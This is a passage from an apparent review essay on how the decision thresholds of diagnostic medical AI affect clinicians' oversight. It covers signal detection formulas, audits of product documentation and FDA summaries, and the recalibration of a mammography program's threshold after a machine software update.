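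It is much harder to justify a threshold this way. Past practice may rest on outdated evidence or on bias against some group of patients, and Patel and colleagues warn that building it into software could make those faults permanent. Doctors' decisions also depend both on how they value the outcomes and on how likely they think the disease is, and the curve can't separate the two. A doctor who wants to treat at a 10% risk but habitually overestimates risk by a factor of two will treat at a real risk of 5% and appear twice as cautious. Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2018), in *Are We Over-Testing?*, compared emergency doctors' decisions to test for heart attack with individual risk estimates and concluded that misjudged risk was a major cause of both over-testing and under-testing. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain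 recommendations*, cite earlier findings that doctors estimate individual risks inaccurately and that the thresholds they name do not match those they act on. They see inferred thresholds as more promising for comparing doctors with one another or with a proposed standard than for prescribing what to do.

The clot studies show both problems. Physicians at the Cleveland Clinic typically said that a 5% risk was high, yet in the 2026 analysis by Mittman and colleagues, half the patients with a predicted risk of 1.25% received preventive drugs. A cost-effectiveness model put the threshold at 1.0%, so on that evidence the doctors' behaviour was more sensible than their stated opinions. But the 2024 analysis, which used patients from a later period at the same hospitals, found the same prescribing rate at a risk of 0.55%. By then the hospitals had introduced a risk calculator that labelled patients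 "high-risk" from 0.75%, and prescribing rose with predicted risk until about that point, then levelled off. Doctors who used the calculator prescribed the drugs to 48% of patients, and those who bypassed it to 76%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and the two analyses may not have used the same version of the risk model. Still, when doctors use a tool with its own cut-off, a threshold inferred from their decisions may partly reflect the cut-off its designers chose.

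## How much an overseer must understand: the competing arguments

Clinicians can't reliably work out a system's threshold from its flags or from their colleagues' habits. Whether this undermines their oversight depends on how much an overseer needs to know, which scholars dispute. Those who study human oversight usually say that it requires knowledge of the system. Several philosophers of medicine reply that doctors have always used tools they don't understand, and that proven reliability is enough.

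### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests due weight. How much of each an overseer needs depends on the context.

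A radiologist who sees a flag on a mammogram but doesn't know the system's threshold has some causal power, because she can dismiss the flag or recall a woman the system didn't flag. She usually can't change the threshold, so the same kind of error will recur with later patients. If the programme takes unflagged scans off her reading list, she has no power over the cancers the system misses.

Epistemic access is the weakest point. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the aim. The radiologist knows a good deal about this woman from the image, but doesn't know whether one in 22 of the system's flags is right or one in seven (the rates at the two thresholds in the earlier example), or what share of cancers it leaves unflagged.

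Thresholds can also affect self-control, which Sterz and colleagues take to include the ability to stay attentive. Their example is someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles whose job is so dull that the mind wanders. A low threshold can make a radiologist's work monotonous too, by producing long runs of false alarms. An overseer's intentions can also suffer. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts when the same person uses a system and oversees it, and a radiologist with a backlog has a reason to welcome fewer flags. She may also let doubtful outputs stand if she must file a report each time she overrides the system.

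On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a clinician who has no way of learning the threshold isn't fully responsible for the harm it causes, even if hospital policy makes her answerable for every diagnosis. The European Union's data protection supervisor warns more generally that adding a human to automated decision-making doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025).

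### The overseer as a detector

An overseer tries to detect errors in a system's outputs, much as a diagnostic classifier is used to detect disease in patients. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore applies signal detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity (how well someone can tell a signal from noise) from response bias (how readily they report a signal). Because "sensitivity" has another meaning for classifiers, "detection ability" is a safer term here.

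*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that a clinician overrules and F the share of correct outputs that she overrules. Then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The first number, d′, measures detection ability, and c measures reluctance to object. A doctor who overrules 70% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones has a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.38. Another who overrules 90% and 30% has the same d′ and a c of −0.38. They are equally good at telling right from wrong, but the second objects more readily.

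Neither is the better overseer in general. The best policy is to overrule an output when the evidence of an error is stronger than

β* = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

Strength of evidence here means how many times more likely the evidence would be if the output were wrong than if it were correct. V_CR is the value of leaving a correct output alone, C_FA is the loss from overruling a correct output, V_H is the value of catching an error, and C_M is the loss from missing an error.

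The first fraction depends on the classifier's threshold. In the earlier example, threshold A had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and threshold B had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Among unflagged people, there are 1,584 correct results for every missed case under A and 470 under B. If errors do the same harm under both thresholds, a clinician needs evidence about 3.4 times as strong to overrule an absent flag under A as under B, and the reverse holds for overruling a flag. Even a clinician with excellent detection ability will object too often to some outputs and too rarely to others if they don't know the threshold.

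A hospital that wanted to measure its overseers' d′ would need plenty of known errors. If a clinician caught three errors out of three, H would be 100% and d′ infinite. A common correction adds half to the count of hits and one to the number of errors, which lowers H to 3.5/4, or 88%. The formula then works, but three cases are still too few to estimate her ability well.

### The case for trusting a proven black box

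The history of medicine suggests that doctors should ask whether a tool works before asking how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is yet certain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

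Requiring models that people can understand may also reduce accuracy, and a less accurate model misses more disease. According to *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, several authors have suggested that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice". The paper still defends interpretability, partly because clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate ones they can't.

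Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, doubt that explanations provide what doctors want from them. To explain a black box, developers often run a second algorithm that produces a heatmap or a decision tree. The doctor then has to trust that this second algorithm, which may be just as opaque, describes the first one correctly. Durán and Jongsma instead propose "computational reliabilism", the view that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's output because evidence from outside the algorithm shows that the system is reliable. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, likewise argues that doctors don't need explanations to judge when to defer to a model.

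These arguments concern a model's inner workings, but one can extend them to thresholds. If a good trial shows that patients do better when their doctors follow a system's flags, a doctor who follows them is doing the right thing, whether or not she knows the cut-off. Telling her the cut-off might even do harm by encouraging her to second-guess a setting the trial has already tested.

Durán and Jongsma consider reliability necessary but not sufficient to justify a physician's action, which also requires deliberation about what is desirable for the patient. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that some of the arguments are compelling, but they focus on this gap between justified belief and justified action. The gap applies to thresholds, because a threshold turns a belief about risk into a recommendation and includes a judgement about how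 serious errors would be.

### What a trial shows to be reliable

A more basic reply starts from the premise that reliability is what counts. A trial tests a model at a particular threshold in a particular population, and the result may not hold if either changes. In the running example, 4.6% of the model's flags are correct under threshold A if 1% of people are ill, while 64% of the same model's flags are correct under threshold B if 10% are ill.

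In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) compare medical AI to drugs. Whether a drug helps, does nothing or poisons the patient depends on the dose, the schedule and the illness. They call the drug and these conditions an "intervention ensemble", and argue that hospitals should evaluate AI the same way. Their main example is IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease. It is approved in the US for adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with the eye disease, and its trial defined success in advance as exceeding 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity. That evidence doesn't support using it on people without diabetes or to find other eye diseases.

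The aspirin example therefore supports disclosing thresholds. Doctors didn't know how aspirin worked, but they knew the dose in each tablet and which patients should take it. A clinician who sees a flag without knowing the threshold or the population behind the test results lacks the equivalent information.

This leaves much of Durán and Jongsma's position intact. A clinician doesn't need to know what each layer of a neural network does, and a heatmap is a poor substitute for test results. If the hospital has confirmed that its threshold and patients match those in the trial, a clinician can reasonably follow the flags without checking the threshold herself. But she is then relying on the system rather than overseeing it. To oversee it, she must sometimes depart from its output, and she can't learn from the trial result when to do so.

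### When the doctor and the system disagree

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines three proposals for handling disagreement between doctors and diagnostic AI. The first is that doctors should defer to the system, because it has learned from more cases than any doctor or is more accurate. The second gives the doctor the final say, as many guidelines do, usually without specifying when to use that authority. The third, from the philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, is to call in a second doctor whenever the system contradicts the first doctor's diagnosis. This takes time, and the second doctor may disagree with both.

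Pozzi and colleagues reject all three as general rules, because disagreements have different sources. The doctor may have evidence that the system lacks, or may weigh the same evidence or risks differently. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, and the doctor prefers to monitor the patient. The doctor might reasonably settle on a third option, a short course of blood thinners.

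A doctor and a diagnostic system can give the same estimate of a patient's risk but differ on whether to act, because their thresholds differ. Suppose both put the chance of cancer at 6%, but the system flags at 5% and the doctor would order a biopsy only at 10%. Asking another radiologist to read the scan would not help, since the difference is about how many biopsies are justified to find one cancer. But a doctor who sees only the flag may conclude that she has overlooked something in the image.

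When the doctor and the system do assess the patient differently, the right response depends on the operating point. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy when the chance of cancer is at least 10%. She estimates that chance from each scan before seeing the system's output. A flag should multiply her estimated odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 4.75 under threshold A and 16 under B. The absence of a flag should multiply them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is 0.06 under A and 0.21 under B. The table applies this to two patients.

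| Patient | Doctor's own estimate | After the output, threshold A | After the output, threshold B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: looks normal to the doctor, but flagged | 2% | 9%, no biopsy | 25%, biopsy |
| Second: looks suspicious to the doctor, but not flagged | 40% | 4%, no biopsy | 12%, biopsy |

Under the high-sensitivity setting, A, the doctor should overrule the flag on the first patient and defer to the system on the second. Under the high-specificity setting, B, she should do the opposite. If she considers the two settings equally likely, her estimates become 12.5% and 8.7%, so she defers both times and makes the wrong choice for one patient whichever setting is in use.

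Experience would help her more with the first patient than with the second, because when a disease is rare she can estimate specificity from the flags, but not sensitivity. If specificity is about 95% and sensitivity is between 50% and 95%, the first patient's risk is between 17% and 28%, and a biopsy is right in either case. The second patient's risk could be between 3% and 26%. A doctor can therefore learn from experience roughly how seriously to take a flag, but someone has to tell her how much the absence of a flag should reassure her.

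The calculation assumes that the doctor's errors and the system's are unrelated. If both tend to err on the same scans, the output adds less information than the table suggests. The calculation also assumes that she forms her estimate independently, but Sterz and colleagues note that seeing an output first can pull a person's judgement towards it. Agreement can mislead for similar reasons. Pozzi and colleagues discuss "false confirmation", where the doctor and the system are both wrong and their agreement makes the doctor more confident.

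If the AI shows a calibrated risk instead of a flag, the doctor no longer needs to know the threshold, but she still needs to know how common the disease is among the people tested. A displayed risk of 8% should raise her suspicion if 1% of them have the disease, but lower it slightly if 10% do.

### Three tasks under one name

Discussions of oversight often combine three tasks that need different evidence: judging a single output, judging the setting, and judging the product as a whole.

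| Task | Question | Evidence needed | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging one output | Is this flag, or its absence, right for this patient? | The scan or record, the patient, the operating point and how common the disease is | The clinician |
| Judging the setting | Does this threshold suit these patients and this clinic? | Outcomes for flagged and unflagged patients, results at other thresholds, and an agreed view of the harms | The deploying institution, with clinicians and a data analyst |
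| Judging the product | Is the model accurate enough, in every group of patients, to be worth using? | Many confirmed cases from several sites, and a comparison with the alternatives | A regulator, an independent evaluator or a large screening programme, with data from the developer |

Some definitions of oversight leave out parts of the table. Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's parameters as oversight, but not monitoring its performance or making engineering decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more broadly, with separate layers for correcting outputs in real time, monitoring and recalibrating the system over longer periods, and enforcing rules and contracts. The broader definition suits thresholds better, because choosing a good threshold requires monitoring performance.

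Skill at judging outputs doesn't enable a clinician to judge the setting or the product. Even a drastic fault in the product can go unnoticed. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gradually reduced an AI's accuracy from 90% to zero, and only six of 48 participants reported noticing the decline without a specific prompt.

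Small hospitals also have too few patients to estimate sensitivity precisely. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points either way, an analyst needs roughly 250 patients with the disease. If 1% of people have it, the analyst must follow up about 25,000 people. A national screening programme can do this, but a single clinic would take years. A clinic can still adjust its threshold to the number of referrals it can handle, as the Manila team did, but it must rely on data from elsewhere to estimate how many cases it is missing.

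Gaube and colleagues sketch how a radiology department might divide oversight. The radiologist overrides wrong outputs, clinical safety officers follow trends on a dashboard, and a governance committee can restrict the system to certain patients. The clinical lead can suspend it and report the problem to the vendor. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes how EU law also splits the duties, making the provider responsible for the system's design and the deployer responsible for organising oversight.

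These people depend on clinicians to report problems, and clinicians need to know the operating point to recognise a problem. Suppose a clinic sees ten patients with cancer a month, and one month its radiologist finds that the system missed three of them. Three or more misses would occur by chance in about one month in three under threshold B, but in only about one month in 87 under threshold A. If the system uses threshold A, she should alert the safety officer at once.

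## Audits of what developers publish about their products

A clinician who wants to know a system's operating point would probably look first in its documentation. Several groups of researchers have audited such documents by collecting what developers publish about a set of products and counting how many items on a checklist it includes. Most of these checklists cover a wide range of topics, from training data to patient consent, and have only a few items about the calibration stage. The six most important facts about that stage are the threshold, the reason for choosing it, the data on which the developer set it, a calibration plot, results at other thresholds, and whether the user can change the setting.

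### Documents written for customers

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, supplies hospitals with prediction models and writes a "model brief" for each. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, liken these briefs to the package insert of a drug. They merged 15 reporting guidelines into 220 items, and four reviewers checked the briefs for Epic's 12 most widely adopted models against these items. Some of the models predict sepsis, falls or general deterioration, but others predict missed appointments or the remaining length of a hospital stay, which are not diagnoses.

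The median brief reported 39% of the items that applied to it. The table shows the items closest to the calibration stage.

| Item | Guidelines requesting it (of 15) | Briefs reporting it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 11 | 12 |
| Sensitivity | 9 | 5 |
| Specificity | 8 | 1 |
| Negative predictive value | 6 | 2 |
| Calibration plot | 6 | 0 |
| Confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty | 10 | 0 |
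| Validation on outside data | 9 | 4 |
| How the model is updated or locally tuned | 8 | 5 |

Every brief included the AUC, which miscalibration can leave unchanged, but none included a calibration plot. Similarly, nearly twice as many of the guidelines call for the AUC as for a calibration plot.

Only one brief included specificity, so at most one gave a full operating point. A hospital that knew how common the outcome was could calculate specificity from sensitivity and positive predictive value, but only five briefs included sensitivity. Even those five may not have named a threshold, because it was optional in the checklist ("ideally at a predefined probability threshold").

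These counts are generous to Epic because Lu and colleagues told the reviewers to give credit when in doubt. A sentence telling the customer to contact a support representative was enough for an item on testing models in a new setting. The counts are also old, as the briefs date from March 2021. After reading a preprint of the audit, Epic added confidence intervals and more detail about missing data and algorithms, but Lu and colleagues do not mention any new calibration plots.

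In Japan, medical software comes with a package insert, as drugs do, and the law requires the insert to include information on safety, efficacy and proper use. In *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026) examined the inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that Japan's regulator had approved by the end of 2024. They mainly checked whether the inserts described the patients in the tests, and no insert gave their age, sex and ethnicity or nationality in full. They also tabulated each product's main results, which show something about thresholds.

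The results that Kikuchi and colleagues recorded include both a sensitivity and a specificity for 15 of the 20 products, a much better record than that of the Epic briefs. They give a cut-off or confidence level for only four products, and more than one for three of those. These counts may be too low, because when an insert gave several results, Kikuchi and colleagues recorded the one that the manufacturer treated as primary.

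Hospitals can compare two confidence thresholds for one of the three products, which looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, because the manufacturer published results for both. It tested the product on 297 images, 106 of them abnormal. At a threshold of 30%, sensitivity was 98.1% and specificity 36.6%. At 65%, sensitivity was 53.8% and specificity 91.6%. The lower threshold therefore found 47 more abnormal images but raised 105 more false alarms, or about two for each extra abnormal image. A hospital can repeat the calculation for its own patients. If 5% of 1,000 patients had pneumonia and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same at each threshold, the lower one would find 22 more cases and raise about 520 more false alarms, or roughly 24 for each extra case.

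For some products, doctors can learn something important from just two figures. A program that marks suspicious areas on breast ultrasound had a sensitivity of 100% per case and a specificity of 2.2%. At that setting it flagged nearly every healthy case in the test, so a doctor should read very little into a flag, though the sensitivity alone would suggest the opposite.

### Documents open to anyone

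Audits of European products started with the simpler question of whether anyone had published a study at all. van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for evidence on 100 AI products with the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union. They found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of them. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, extended the search to 173 products and to papers published up to March 2023. They sorted the papers by what each one measured, on a scale from diagnostic accuracy through patient outcomes to costs. A paper can rank high on that scale without stating a threshold, so readers can learn little about the calibration stage from such a review.

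In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) gathered what vendors had made public about the 14 radiology products then listed in the EU's medium-to-high risk class IIb, drawing on websites, open-access papers and the EU's device database. One researcher scored each product on 55 questions, giving one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%.

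Most of the useful information came from scientific papers. The four products without an open-access paper scored below 12%, and none had published clinical validation results. Only four of the other ten had results broken down by site. No vendor had published an analysis of how certain its model's predictions were, which is the finding closest to probability calibration. The survey's outline does not mention thresholds.

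*Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* (2022) used an earlier version of the survey and reported higher scores, between 59% and 67%, for three medical AI tools. The researchers name business constraints as one of the main obstacles to fuller answers. The questions and products were different, so the scores are only loosely comparable, but the gap is consistent with developers knowing a good deal that they don't publish.

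The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for most devices it lets onto the market. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations of AI devices up to June 2026. About 96% went through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

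Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. They found a sensitivity in 24.0% of the summaries, a specificity in 22.0%, and a positive predictive value in 6.2%. They also searched for calibration results, but their article gives no figure for them. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the summaries of all 168 devices authorized in 2024. They found a sensitivity in 32.1%, and both a sensitivity and a specificity in 29.2%. This suggests some improvement, though the two teams may have counted somewhat differently.

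A third audit, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), covered devices up to August 2024. According to Applied Radiology's *Gaps in Clinical Data for FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), 55.9% of the 903 devices had public data on clinical performance. RAPS (2025), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, reports that sensitivity, specificity and AUC were typically missing.

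These percentages somewhat overstate the gap, because many devices on the FDA's list don't flag disease. Alshahrani classed about a quarter of the entries as imaging systems, such as scanners with AI built in, and sensitivity may not apply to software that only sharpens an image. If a quarter of the 168 devices from 2024 were of this kind, the share reporting both figures would rise from 29% of all devices to 39% of the rest, and most summaries would still lack an operating point.

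AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports that a team from MIT Critical Care searched for registered prospective trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. The team could link only 34 devices (2.5%) to one, and only 12 of those had posted results. So even if doctors can trust a black box once trials have proved it, for most products a clinician can't point to a public trial of this kind in place of knowing the threshold.

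### Which calibration choices the auditors checked

The table shows how the five audits of document contents with the most detailed results relate to the calibration stage. "Not checked" means that the researchers did not list the item among the things they looked for.

| | Lu and colleagues | Kikuchi and colleagues | Fehr and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Almarie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
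| Documents | 12 Epic briefs | 20 Japanese inserts | Public material on 14 EU products | 691 FDA summaries | 168 FDA summaries |
| Threshold stated | No separate figure | Not scored; at least 4 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Reason for the threshold | No separate figure | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Data used to set it | No separate figure | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
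| Calibration | Plot in 0 | Not checked | Not checked; no analysis of uncertainty in any | Checked, no figure given | Not checked |
| Results at other thresholds | No separate figure | Not scored; at least 3 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| User can change the setting | Updating or local tuning described in 5 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The audits show that published documents often omit the results of the calibration stage, such as sensitivity and specificity. Hardly anyone has counted how often developers disclose the choices behind those results, so the audits don't support the broader conclusions people sometimes draw from them. An auditor could fill much of this gap with little effort by adding a few questions to an existing checklist and rereading the same documents.

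*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), a review, did check whether thresholds were reported, but in research papers rather than product documents. It examined 87 records of studies that compared how well diagnostic models work for different groups of patients. Only 36% stated the decision threshold and how the researchers chose it, even though such comparisons depend heavily on the threshold. Researchers have fewer commercial reasons than vendors to withhold this information, so secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Many researchers may not think the threshold needs reporting.

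Almarie and colleagues also found that in 2024, 28 of the 168 devices (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan, under which the FDA agrees in advance to specified updates of the algorithm. They didn't record whether any of the plans cover the threshold. If one did, an update could make the published threshold out of date, so a hospital that had noted it at purchase would need to hear about each update.

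### What appears on the screen

When the documents omit the threshold, how much a clinician loses depends on what the product displays. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) catalogues the outputs of products that help clinicians interpret medical images. It uses the public summaries of 140 FDA clearances from January 2016 to October 2023, which covered 104 products, and sorts the products into five types, whose names all start with CAD, for computer-assisted detection or diagnosis.

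| Type | Share of products | What the user receives | What a threshold decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (CADt) | 59% | A flag that moves a case up the reading queue, with no mark on the image | Which cases a clinician may read sooner |
| Detection (CADe) | 19% | Marks on the image | Which spots get a mark |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Part of the remaining 22% | Usually a score or category, without a search for lesions across the scan | Where one category ends and the next begins |
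| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Part of the remaining 22% | Marks, with a score or category for the lesion or the whole case | Which spots get a mark, and any boundaries between categories |
| Autonomous (CADa) | Part of the remaining 22% | A finished interpretation without a clinician's review | Which result each scan gets |

Yes-or-no outputs were by far the most common, mainly because triage and detection products dominate the market. Among products with more detailed outputs, numerical scores were about three times as common as categories such as low, medium and high. So for most products, someone has applied a threshold before the clinician sees the result, and the display does not show how close the case came to it.

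The output also varies with the disease. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage tools, so a radiologist using any of them received a flag or no flag. The 14 products for breast cancer covered four of the types, so a radiologist might see a flag, a mark or a score, depending on which product the hospital had bought. McNamara and colleagues report that the FDA wrote to health care providers to remind them that triage software for blocked brain arteries is not diagnostic and can't rule out a blockage. The agency evidently thought some users might take the absence of a flag to mean that there was no blockage.

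Many products other than triage tools offer some form of explanation, most often a box or heatmap marking the suspicious area. The location helps a radiologist check one output, but it does not show how suspicious an area had to be for the product to draw a box. McNamara and colleagues did not extract thresholds, so their catalogue shows how many products depend on a threshold but not how many developers disclose it.

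Some diagnostic products have no set threshold for their developers to disclose. Diagnocat, a commercial program for dental X-rays and scans, reports a probability for each condition and leaves the dentist to decide whether the condition is present. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software in Intraoral, Panoramic, and CBCT Imaging* (2026) reports a test of the program. The researchers needed a cut-off to calculate its accuracy, but the manufacturer did not specify one when asked. They chose 50%, reasoning that above this level a condition is more likely present than absent. Two dentists using the program could apply quite different cut-offs, with no guidance from the manufacturer on which is better.

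### What a missing item proves

A developer may tell its customers things that it doesn't tell the public. Fehr and colleagues say that their scores do not measure how open vendors are with customers or regulators. One of the 14 products they scored was CAD4TB, the tuberculosis program used in the Manila screening project. The project team knew the manufacturer's recommended threshold and could change the setting, but a survey of public documents might not have revealed either fact.

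An FDA summary that doesn't mention a threshold doesn't show that the reviewers never considered one, because confidentiality rules keep part of the manufacturer's submission out of the summary. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) distinguishes what a manufacturer submits, what the FDA's reviewers evaluate, and what the public sees. Lin and colleagues report that they found nothing relevant to their analysis in the devices' instructions for use. This is some evidence that the instructions don't supply what the summaries leave out, but the analysis wasn't about thresholds.

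Asking vendors for information they haven't published doesn't always work. For *How AI should be used in radiology* (2024), researchers asked the vendors of CE-marked products to submit or verify a statement of what each product is for, which is about the least sensitive information they could have requested. The vendors of 46 of the 203 products did not respond. A hospital about to sign a contract has more leverage than a researcher and may well get a better answer.

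The scores also depend on how the auditors worked. Lu and colleagues' reviewers agreed on 76% of their judgements before a fifth person settled the differences. Fehr and colleagues may have missed some documents because they spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website, reasoning that real users would hardly spend hours searching. Lu and colleagues also warn against reading much into overall completion rates, because items such as sensitivity and missing data aren't interchangeable. A product could score 60% by describing its training data well and still not state a threshold.

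Documents can be out of date or inconsistent with one another. Only 5 of 11 Epic briefs specified the model version they described, and a new version may have a different threshold. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared marketing material with FDA summaries for 119 devices and found discrepancies for 12.6%, including devices marketed as using AI without clearance for it.

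Longer documents are not necessarily more useful. Lu and colleagues consider 220 items burdensome for developers to report and overwhelming for users to read. Lui and Wang offer a hypothesis for others to test, that dense technical summaries can look comprehensive while giving readers few openings to question them. The pneumonia insert gives sensitivity and specificity at two thresholds, which is more than most of the Japanese inserts appear to offer. But 36% of its test images were abnormal, and a doctor who sees pneumonia much less often would badly underestimate the false alarms at the lower threshold if she assumed the same mix among her own patients.

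## Tests of fixed thresholds at new hospitals and on new equipment

The figures in a product's documents describe how it performed on the developer's test patients. At a new hospital, its sensitivity and specificity can change, as well as its positive predictive value. If a different X-ray machine or patient group moves the scores up or down, a fixed threshold produces a new operating point. Documents written beforehand can't give this operating point, so researchers measure it by running the product on cases from the new site with known outcomes.

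### An accurate model that recalled half the women

Mia, a program from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1. Kheiron's threshold for recalling a woman for further tests was 0.1117. Researchers from the University of Aberdeen and the local health service, NHS Grampian, tested whether this threshold would work in their region and published the results in 2023. All five of the region's mammography machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions models. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from several manufacturers, including Hologic, but nobody had evaluated it on this model.

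The test covered 55,916 screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. Human readers had already judged them, and clinical records showed which women turned out to have cancer. Kheiron ran Mia without access to the outcomes, and university data scientists calculated the results in a secure system that the company couldn't enter. Mia ranked the women very well, with an AUC of 0.95, and at Kheiron's threshold it caught 438 of the 450 cancers that screening had detected (97.3%). But it would also have recalled 26,671 women (47.7%), compared with the 5.0% recalled by the human readers.

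Mia's scores overstated the cancer risk of the women it flagged at least fivefold on average. All 26,671 of these women scored at least 0.1117, so if the scores had been true probabilities, at least 2,979 of them would have had cancer. Screening had detected cancer in only 438, a positive predictive value of 1.6%. Another 156 women in the dataset developed cancer between screening rounds, but even if Mia had flagged all of them, the figure would rise only to 2.2%. By the formula that links thresholds to harms, a true risk of 0.1117 corresponds to accepting about eight false alarms for each additional cancer found, whereas Mia produced 60 false alarms for each cancer it found at this threshold.

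A clinic can run the same check on any product that reports scores from 0 to 1. If the scores are calibrated, the positive predictive value can't be lower than the threshold, except by chance, because every flagged patient scored at or above it. The clinic only has to follow up the patients the product flags. A product that passes may still be miscalibrated, but if it clearly fails, its scores can't be read as probabilities.

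The researchers then gave Kheiron 16,204 of the examinations with their outcomes, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, and the company proposed a new threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers applied it month by month, they saw Mia's recall rate jump on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. Using information stored with the images, they traced the jumps to an update of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8 on those dates. Mia itself had not changed, but it recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women a month on the old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new. The first human reader's recall rate stayed in roughly the same range throughout, so nobody could have predicted from the readers' own work that the new images would affect Mia.

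Kheiron therefore set two thresholds, 0.2712 for images taken before the update and 0.4319 for images taken after it. The researchers tested them on 45,444 examinations that the company had not used for tuning. Screening had detected 303 cancers in these examinations.

| | Mia at 0.1117 | Mia at the two new thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
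| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

With the new thresholds, Mia missed 21 more cancers than with the old one but raised 16,012 fewer false alarms, or about 760 fewer for each additional missed cancer. Few screening programmes would want to return to the old threshold. The recall rate was 13.0%, still above the British limit of 9%. But that limit applies to two readers with a third to settle disagreements, and Kheiron recommends using Mia alongside a human reader. Mia also flagged 47 of the 138 cancers in this group that were found between screening rounds, which the readers had missed or could not have seen.

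University data scientists noticed both faults. To detect the update's effect, they needed only recall rates by machine and month and the version numbers stored with the images. A hospital could collect these without knowing any diagnoses. Setting the new thresholds required the company's cooperation and confirmed diagnoses from the hospital. The researchers suggest that an adjustable threshold would let screening centres set thresholds themselves, but they expect many centres to lack the data or the expertise.

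### The same score from different machines

A programme would easily notice a system that recalls half of all women, but a threshold that is too high for one type of machine is harder to notice because it produces fewer flags and nobody complains. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. They ran ProFound AI, iCAD's program for scoring mammograms from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from six screening sites with three types of machine. They used regional cancer registry records to identify cancers diagnosed within a year of a normal result.

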